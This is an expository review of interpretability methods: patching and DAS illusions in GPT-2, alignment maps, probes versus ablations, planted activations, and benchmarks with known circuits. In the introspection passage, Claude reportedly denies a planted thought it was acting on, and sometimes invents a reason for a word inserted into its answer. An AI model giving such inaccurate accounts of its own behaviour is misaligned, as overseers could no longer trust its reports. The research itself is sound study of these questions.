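They support this with a small network from the original paper. It turns an input *x* into three activations, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. Makelov and colleagues treat the third activation as the real carrier of *x*. If *x* is 1 and the donor has 5, patching the third activation changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of this direction has no effect on the output, and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching only the part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output only to 1.8. The test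 for the illusion would therefore also classify the third activation as an illusion.

This calculation depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. If we rescale it to length one, the patch changes the output to 5, so the real carrier passes. Wu and colleagues incorrectly state that rescaling would make the loss larger. But their objection to the test still holds in a different form, because the supposedly illusory direction in this network also passes, so the test can't distinguish between the two.

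The test does work in the example with *u* and *d*. The part of (1, 1)/√2 that is read there is (0, 1), and patching along it does nothing. The difference is that the concept bypasses the tested site on its way to the output. Information can also bypass a transformer's feed-forward layer through the residual stream, so the objection is weaker for the real experiment than for the small network.

Wu and colleagues also question how much the trained direction achieved. It changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything, while the model normally gets over 90% of these sentences right. The gap between the scores can shrink by half without changing the answer, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with effects like this one would be enough to change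 the answer. On average, GPT-2 makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Closing 47% of the gap would reduce that to roughly 6 times, a real effect but too weak to show that anyone had found the variable.

The experiment on facts has a different weakness, because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that training could find many directions that produce one particular answer, and few of them would work for other facts. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) also say that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this version and the reply.

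The two sides agree about where the information is. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and could control the answer in 70% of cases from the residual stream, but in only 4% from the feed-forward layer. They traced most of the signal to the attention heads of the same layer, but patching worked well only when they included nearly all of the heads.

They still disagree about what to call a direction that the network doesn't normally use. The feed-forward layer could contain two signals about the name's position that always cancel out, and patching one of them would then reveal something real. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it unlikely, because their account predicts such directions in every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate. For a location claim, the label matters less than whether the site affects the output in ordinary runs. Patching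 the whole site is a simple way to check this. If patching the direction works but patching the whole site doesn't, the claim needs further evidence.

### Activations that no input produces

The patched activation (0, −1) in the example never occurs in an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often produce such unnatural states. They consider a change harmless if later layers ignore it or if it stays within a range where the network behaves the same way, and harmful if it activates a route that is otherwise inactive, as in the illusion. They also added a penalty to the search for directions, which keeps patched activations closer to natural ones.

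Reviewing a patch therefore takes more than measuring how far it moves activations from their natural values. In the example with *u* and *d*, setting *u* to 1,000 would be very unnatural but harmless, while setting *d* to −1 changes the answer. A researcher can compare how later components behave after the patch with how they behave when the input itself changes. If both the intermediate steps and the final answer match, the patch is more likely to have worked through the mechanism the network normally uses.

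Such comparisons become more important when the search is more flexible. DAS reads the site linearly, by looking for a direction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible function that translates activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm, and called it an alignment map. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, an alignment map exists between any network and any algorithm. In one experiment, they used language models with random weights, which can't solve the task with the two names. The maps still scored 100% on the usual test, in which a researcher patches a variable and checks whether the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

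A learned map can make even a random network give the right answers. The network's activations still differ between inputs, so the map can learn to translate them into "position of the name" and "everything else". The researcher then combines the donor's position with everything else from the original run and translates the result back. This combination usually matches no natural activation, so nothing in the network determines what it should become. The map can therefore learn the task itself, as a powerful probe can, and turn the combination into an activation that happens to produce the right answer.

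Limiting the map to linear functions makes this harder, but the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer was linear too. As with probes, researchers should fit the same kind of map to random networks for comparison, and test it on names that don't appear in training.

### When readability and control disagree

Probes and interventions often identify different parts of a network. *Much Easier Said Than Done* compared the two methods in four image classifiers and found only a weak relationship between the units that probes identified and those whose removal did damage. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity predicted the damage better than selectivity alone.

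Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, report two instructive cases in models that process both text and images. They took the average activation for text, subtracted the average for images, and used the result as a direction *v*. While the model answered questions without images, they removed this direction from its activations:

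new *h* = *h* − α(*h*·*v*)*v*.

With α = 1, the direction is gone completely. They compared questions about following a route with questions about logical expressions.

In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction after a single early layer lowered accuracy on routes by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on logic by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Putting some of the signal back one layer later recovered 8 points. Yet the direction accounted for only 0.14% of the variation in activations at the early layer, so a search among the main directions of variation would have missed it. A probe would have done better, because the direction was also most readable at that layer.

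BAGEL has separate routes for understanding images and for generating them. On the understanding route, a probe that used only the text–image direction reached 73% accuracy, well above probes that used random directions. But removing that direction did not harm accuracy on spatial questions more than on logical ones, and if anything harmed it less. Removing up to 32 directions at once did not selectively harm spatial questions either. With 16 directions removed, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial questions and by 32.3 on the others.

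| Model and route | What a simple measurement suggests | What removal does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon-7B | The direction carries very little of the variation | Large loss on routes, none on logic |
| BAGEL, understanding | A probe can read the direction | No selective loss on spatial questions |

A direction can therefore be more important than the amount of variation indicates, or less important than probe accuracy indicates. However, the BAGEL result doesn't prove that the model ignores the direction, because other components may have made up for the loss, as they do in GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that spatial information on this route is spread out and mixed with other abilities, which fits the damage to both kinds of question.

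On BAGEL's generation route, removing half of the corresponding direction hurt spatial questions more, by 16.8 points. But the same intervention reduced accuracy by 53.6 points on a set of school mathematics problems and by 25.2 points on another set of logic questions, so calling this direction spatial is misleading. Whether an effect appears selective depends on which control questions the researcher chooses, and here testing a wider range changed the result.

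A direction can also seem unimportant because the researcher estimated it badly. Removing the text–image direction from Chameleon-30B had no selective effect when Zhang and colleagues computed the direction from the embedding table, as they had for the smaller model. When they computed it from activations for real images, removing it in the middle layers produced a gap of 33.2 points between the two kinds of question.

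### Planting a representation with no source

Researchers can remove a representation to test whether a network needs it, or plant one to test whether any part of the network uses it. To plant a concept, they record the activations that go with it and add them to a run whose input doesn't refer to it. If the output then reflects the concept, the information must have come from the planted activations, because the run has no other source for it. Ordinary patching also inserts information from another run, but it usually replaces one value of a concept with another, whereas planting supplies a value where the input gives none.

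*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) studies how models that learn to remove noise from images respond to visual illusions. Some of the images contained two patches of the same colour that look different to people because of their surroundings. In one model, 140 channels in a middle layer responded differently to the two patches. Setting these channels to zero reduced the difference in the next part of the network by 43.8%, while setting random sets of channels to zero reduced it by 4.7%. The researchers had chosen the 140 channels using the same 35 images they tested. When they left the tested image out of the selection, the median reduction was 21.8%.

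The researchers then copied the activations from the illusions into versions of the pictures without the misleading surroundings. If the models used these activations to set the brightness of the patches, the colours should have shifted. No model showed a measurable shift, even after a single step of noise removal, before later steps could correct it.

In some of these models, shortcuts that carry image details around the middle layers could have overridden the planted activations, but a transformer without such shortcuts showed no shift either. In the model with the 140 channels, removing the illusion channels slightly later in the network disturbed the image less than removing random ones. These results suggest that the models compute something about the illusion that has little influence on the final image. However, Ranka and Chopra measured only pixels, so the activations could still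 affect something else.

Researchers can also test whether anything in a language model reads an inserted state by asking the model about it. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a direction for that word. He then told the model that he might insert a thought into its activations, added one of 50 such directions, and asked whether it detected anything.

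An answer counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before naming the word and then identified the concept correctly. The order matters because a planted direction also makes related words more likely, so a model that has just written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer from its own text that someone has interfered. A report that comes first shows that something in the network responded to the planted state before the text could reveal it.

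Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. It never reported a thought in 100 runs where none had been planted. When the direction was too weak, the model usually detected nothing, and when it was too strong, the model's answers became confused or dominated by the concept. In some runs, the model denied detecting a thought but wrote text that clearly reflected the concept, so the planted state must have affected the components that choose words without affecting the model's report.

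Lindsey also planted directions while asking control questions whose correct answer is "no". This did not make the model generally more likely to agree, which helps to rule out the simpler explanation that any disturbance makes it say "yes". The disturbance could still make the model more likely to report something unusual. The correct names show that it had access to the concept itself, but they could partly come from the same effect that makes related words more likely.

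In another of his experiments, he put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's own answer and then asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called it an accident. When he also planted the direction for "bread" before the word appeared, the model more often said that the word was intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Planting the direction for a word unrelated to "bread" didn't have this effect. Some part of the model therefore seems to compare what it wrote with earlier activations, and the planted direction can distort this comparison.

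These experiments show that later components can read a state that has no source in the input. They don't show that the network produces the same state by itself, since the added direction may be stronger than any natural one or combine unnaturally with the other activations. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a wrong layer, an unsuitable strength or a response from later components could each hide a component that normally reads the state.

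In the missing-photo example, a researcher could plant a labrador's direction, taken from photos, and ask for the breed's country of origin. If the model's answer fits the labrador under the same controls as for patching, that would show that later components can use the planted breed to look up a fact. To find out whether the model's own mirages use this state, the researcher would need to look for it in runs without planting.

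## Testing the methods on networks whose answer is known

When two methods point to different sites in GPT-2, researchers usually fall back on the model's behaviour to judge between them. They keep only the components and connections that a method picked out, called a circuit, replace the activations everywhere else, and check whether the network still does the task. Mueller and colleagues calculate

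faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything replaced) ÷ (full network's score − score with everything replaced).

A value of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the whole network does. But as with any ablation, the result depends on the choice of replacement activations. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, warns that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods. A circuit can also preserve the behaviour without being the one the network normally uses.

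In a network with a known circuit, researchers can check directly whether a method finds it. If the method fails, they need a good explanation before they trust it on a model like GPT-2.

### Four ways to build in the answer

The simplest way to know what each part of a network does is to write the network as a program. Tracr (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) translates short programs into transformer weights. The programming language, RASP, only has operations that attention and feed-forward layers can carry out, so the researcher knows which component performs each step. But the resulting networks are not much like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024) that most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero, and that different concepts never overlap in the same activations. A method may find the circuit only because little else is active.

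Gupta and colleagues therefore train a more ordinary network to imitate the compiled one. They assign each step of the program to a component of the new network. During training, they copy the value of a step from one run into another, in both networks, and train the new network to match the compiled one's output.

A network can still pass this test when components with no assigned step affect its answer. Suppose the program computes 3*x* + 2 and only one of the new network's three components has a step assigned to it. The other two could also affect the result. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also patch the unassigned components and penalise any change in the answer. Their benchmark contains 86 networks.

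The known answer holds only for the kind of input used in training. On other inputs, such as rerouted ones, the unassigned components might start to matter. Some of them affected the output when Gupta and colleagues set them to zero, which may mean that the intended circuits differ slightly from the true ones, or just that zero ablation is unreliable. The benchmark assigns steps to whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, so it can't test whether a method finds the right direction within one.

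A third approach writes new information into chosen weights of an ordinary language model. Chang and colleagues did this in INJ, a benchmark they introduced in 2023, and checked whether localisation methods could find those weights. Their other benchmark, DEL, tests whether a model loses a memorised text when the neurons a method finds are removed. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that every method struggled to erase the text without harming other memorised texts, because the neurons tended to be relevant to those as well.

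*LACUNA* (2026) injects personal details into OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters by training them while allowing only selected weights to change. The trained models scored close to the originals on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so they are much more realistic test cases than the small networks in InterpBench.

However, injection only determines where the new information is stored. In the network from Anna's trip, a researcher could write the link between an invented city and its country into layer 9. They would know where the network gets the country, but the network's existing weights would still carry the city to the final position and turn the country into a language.

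*Gradient Routing* (2024) controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. During training, an error signal travels backwards through the layers and determines how each weight changes. The method multiplies this signal by a mask, usually 1 where the signal may pass and 0 where it may not, and uses different masks for different examples. The mask doesn't change the activations. A researcher could let texts labelled as medical change the weights in only one region. But the rest of the network could still learn some medicine from unlabelled texts, so the researcher would have to check by ablation that the knowledge is confined to that region.

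| Construction | What is known | What may not carry over to ordinary models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiled program | Which component performs each step | Most weights are zero and concepts never overlap |
| Circuit training | Which heads and layers matter on the training task | The networks are very small and perform a single task |
| Injected facts | Which weights changed to store the fact | Ordinary training may spread a fact over more weights |
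| Gradient routing | Which region could learn from which examples | Ordinary training doesn't confine learning to a region |

### How well the methods do

Mueller and colleagues trained a network to use a known circuit for the sentences about Ann and Tom. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above one outside it. The table compares these scores with a behavioural measure for GPT-2 small on the same task. This measure is the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 1 over many circuit sizes, so lower is better.

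| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 (distance) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimating the patching effects from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over several intermediate activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Comparing activations, without any intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |

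Patching each connection was the best method on GPT-2, but did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because the method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it ignores what happens when several connections change together. Neither reason obviously explains why the method tended to rank the true connections below the others. Its score was so far below 0.5 that reversing the ranking would have given about 0.72.

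Mueller and colleagues conclude that another gradient method, which averages over intermediate inputs instead of activations, was the best overall. On the known circuit, however, it scored 0.71, lower than the simpler estimate.

The two columns come from different networks, so they don't show that the two measures disagree about the same network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, with several methods run on 16 networks with known circuits, nearly all from InterpBench. Precision is the share of the selected connections that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit that the method found. For these two measures, a method could select at most as many connections as the true circuit has. The first three columns show medians, and the last shows the mean.

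| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC: patching and removing connections one by one | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Averaged gradients | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Simple gradients | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Learning which components to keep | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

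ACDC typically missed over 40% of the circuit despite its AUROC of 0.98. A method can miss that much and still score high because the true circuits are small, with a median of 5.7% of all connections. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections, 57 of which form the circuit, and a method ranks 50 wrong ones above all 57. Each true connection still ranks above 893 of the 943 wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.95, but only 7 of the top 57 are correct, a precision of 12%. The methods in the table did much better than that, and about ten times better than chance, but a researcher who used them to identify the circuit would still have got a large part of it wrong.

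Here the two kinds of score rank the methods differently on the same networks. Learning which connections to keep was almost as good as ACDC at preserving behaviour, but it found less of the true circuit than simple gradients did, even though simple gradients were much worse at preserving behaviour. This makes sense because training a method to preserve behaviour doesn't favour the original circuit over another one that works.

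Tan and colleagues also trained a network to recognise circuits from examples with known answers. It reached a median AUROC of 0.95 on new cases, but its precision was only 0.53. The new cases were built the same way as the training cases, so the network could also have learned to recognise signs of that process.

In their original tests, Gupta and colleagues found that simple gradients did poorly. The gradients in their networks were very small, perhaps because they had trained each network until it passed every intervention test. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their benchmark won't give faithful results in the most advanced models either. I don't think this follows, since a failure caused by unusually small gradients might not occur in an ordinary model. Simple gradients also did much better in the newer comparison, which suggests that researchers shouldn't reject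 a method after a single test.

Researchers still make little use of known answers when they measure progress. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits, and several of the methods improved on the best behavioural scores. The published results don't include a known-circuit score for any of the eight.

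Mueller and colleagues' benchmark also has a part about concepts, but it uses ordinary models and variables that the researchers expect to find there, such as the country a city is in. In Gemma-2 2B, a trained direction (DAS) gave the expected answers in 67% of tests at the best layer, compared with 57% for copying the whole state. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features without using labels, scored 56%, and selecting individual numbers from the activations scored 65%. Half of the tests required the answer to stay the same, so a patch that did nothing would have scored about 50%.

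Another expected variable is the carried 1 in additions such as 17 + 25. All methods did badly on it, scoring at chance in Gemma and at most 65% in Llama-3.1 8B. Perhaps the methods failed to find the variable, or perhaps the models add numbers in some other way. In a network built to carry the 1, only the first explanation would be possible.

None of these comparisons includes ordinary probes, which are classifiers trained to read a concept. The methods that learn which parts to keep are sometimes called subnetwork probing, but they search for a set of components that can do the task. It is therefore unclear how often an ordinary probe would pick the planted site over a leftover copy in networks like these.

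### Parts that matter only in combination

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a network of 24 components with known relationships. Three components are critical. Three pairs are redundant, so the network needs only one member of each. Another three pairs are synergistic and contribute only while both members work. Two components are replaceable because each has an inactive duplicate that can be switched in. The other five contribute little or nothing.

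Let *C* be how much the output changes when components are removed. The interaction between components *i* and *j* is

*J* = *C*(*i* and *j*) − *C*(*i*) − *C*(*j*).

If removing either member of a redundant pair alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the output by 0.3, then *J* = 0.3 − 0 − 0 = 0.3. In a synergistic pair, removing either member alone may change the output by 0.3, and removing the other as well makes no further difference, so *J* = 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.3.

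Removing components one at a time identified the critical ones perfectly in all 20 versions of the network, as did using gradients or the size of the weights. To find the other relationships, Tomaszewski removed 56 of the 276 pairs of components, tried eight substitutions, and trained a model to predict the results of the remaining tests. The table shows average precision, which is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one.

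| Relationship | Single removals only | With pairs and substitutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Replaceable | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Synergistic | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Three of the 276 pairs are correct, so the chance level is 0.011. Single removals scored exactly that for redundancy and synergy. They couldn't have done better, because adding up two separate effects means assuming that *J* is zero for every pair.

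Removing each of the 276 pairs in turn would have revealed the synergistic ones, because Tomaszewski had checked beforehand that the pairs had the intended interactions. The search failed because the model couldn't predict synergy from 56 tests. In a large network, researchers can test only a tiny fraction of all pairs and would face the same problem.

In a second experiment, increasing the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 reduced the average prediction error from 0.034 to 0.015. Choosing pairs that seemed likely to interact was no more efficient than choosing them at random.

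For most pairs, however, adding up single effects was more accurate than the trained model, with an average error of 0.004 against 0.027 in the first experiment. On built-in interactions held out for testing, the trained model was more accurate, with an error of 0.028 against 0.054. A method can therefore have a low average error and still fail on the few pairs where a researcher is most likely to misjudge what a component does. The roles in this hand-built network are also much more distinct than those in a trained network, where a component may be partly redundant and partly synergistic.

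### Visual input to the auditory cortex

In the 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues began operating on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye would grow into the auditory thalamus, which normally passes signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. Recordings later showed that cells in the auditory cortex responded to light and formed a map of the visual field. Many responded to particular orientations or directions of movement, like cells in the visual cortex.

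In 2000, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether rewired ferrets could use these signals. They trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, then showed them lights they could detect only through the rewired pathway. The ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights. They could also distinguish striped patterns through this pathway, though less sharply than through the normal one.

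Calling this region "auditory" because of its usual input would misdescribe its function in these animals. But the animals had received the new input from an early age, so the experiments don't show what an adult's auditory cortex would do with signals from the eye.

### A test with two channels

The most direct test of localisation methods would vary both the channel used to train a network and the channel used to test it. No study found so far has done this in full, but the dog-or-cat example suggests a design.

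Each network can receive the animal's identity through a photo or a caption. It also gets a context cue that is right 70% of the time and an instruction to name either the animal or the other animal. The instruction keeps the researcher from mistaking a site that holds the final answer for one that represents the animal. The researcher trains one group of networks with photos, one with captions, and one with a photo or a caption chosen at random. Matching networks in the three groups start with the same weights and see the same animals in the same order.

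Some training examples should have neither a photo nor a caption, so that the best the network can do is guess from the cue. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly trains models on samples with parts removed, so that missing parts are familiar during testing.

Training with both channels doesn't guarantee that a network will develop a shared representation. It could store the animal from the photo at site P and the animal from the caption at site Q, with the output step reading both. The researcher therefore has to build the answer into each network, using the same kind of training as InterpBench with all three kinds of input. Half of the networks trained with both channels get a single shared site F, and the other half get P and Q. The table shows what a perfect method would find.

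| Network | Photo | Caption | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with photos | F holds the animal | F holds a guess | F holds a guess |
| Trained with both, shared site | F holds the animal | F holds the animal | F holds a guess |
| Trained with both, separate sites | P holds the animal | Q holds the animal | P and Q hold nothing, and the output step uses the cue |

For networks trained with captions, the first two results in the top row are swapped. If a method works for only one of these groups, it may depend on how the inputs are arranged.

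The researcher fits each method on the network's usual channel, then applies it unchanged in the intact, rerouted and absent conditions. If the network was trained with both channels, the researcher does this once with each as the usual one. Each method must return either one site as the shared representation or no site, using a threshold set in advance. The researcher then counts how often the method returns F, part of the source, a site on the route, or something else. In a network with separate sites, the correct result is no site.

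These counts should be compared with chance. If a network has 200 sites and 40 of them belong to the source, a method that picks a site at random will pick one of the source's sites 20% of the time and F only 0.5% of the time. The number of networks matters more than the number of prompts, because a method may make the same mistake on every prompt in a network. Tomaszewski likewise treated each network as a single observation. A method that is right on 14 of 20 networks has a success rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%.

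In the toy network, patching identified the source in early layers and F in later ones, so the researcher has to decide before the test how to combine results across layers. It is much harder to predict how gradient methods would do.

The researcher should also train a second set of networks on the same data without building in any sites, so that only the source is known. If the methods that found F in the first set also agree in the second, their success may carry over to ordinary models. If they identify different sites, they may have succeeded only because the first set's training made F unusually easy to find.
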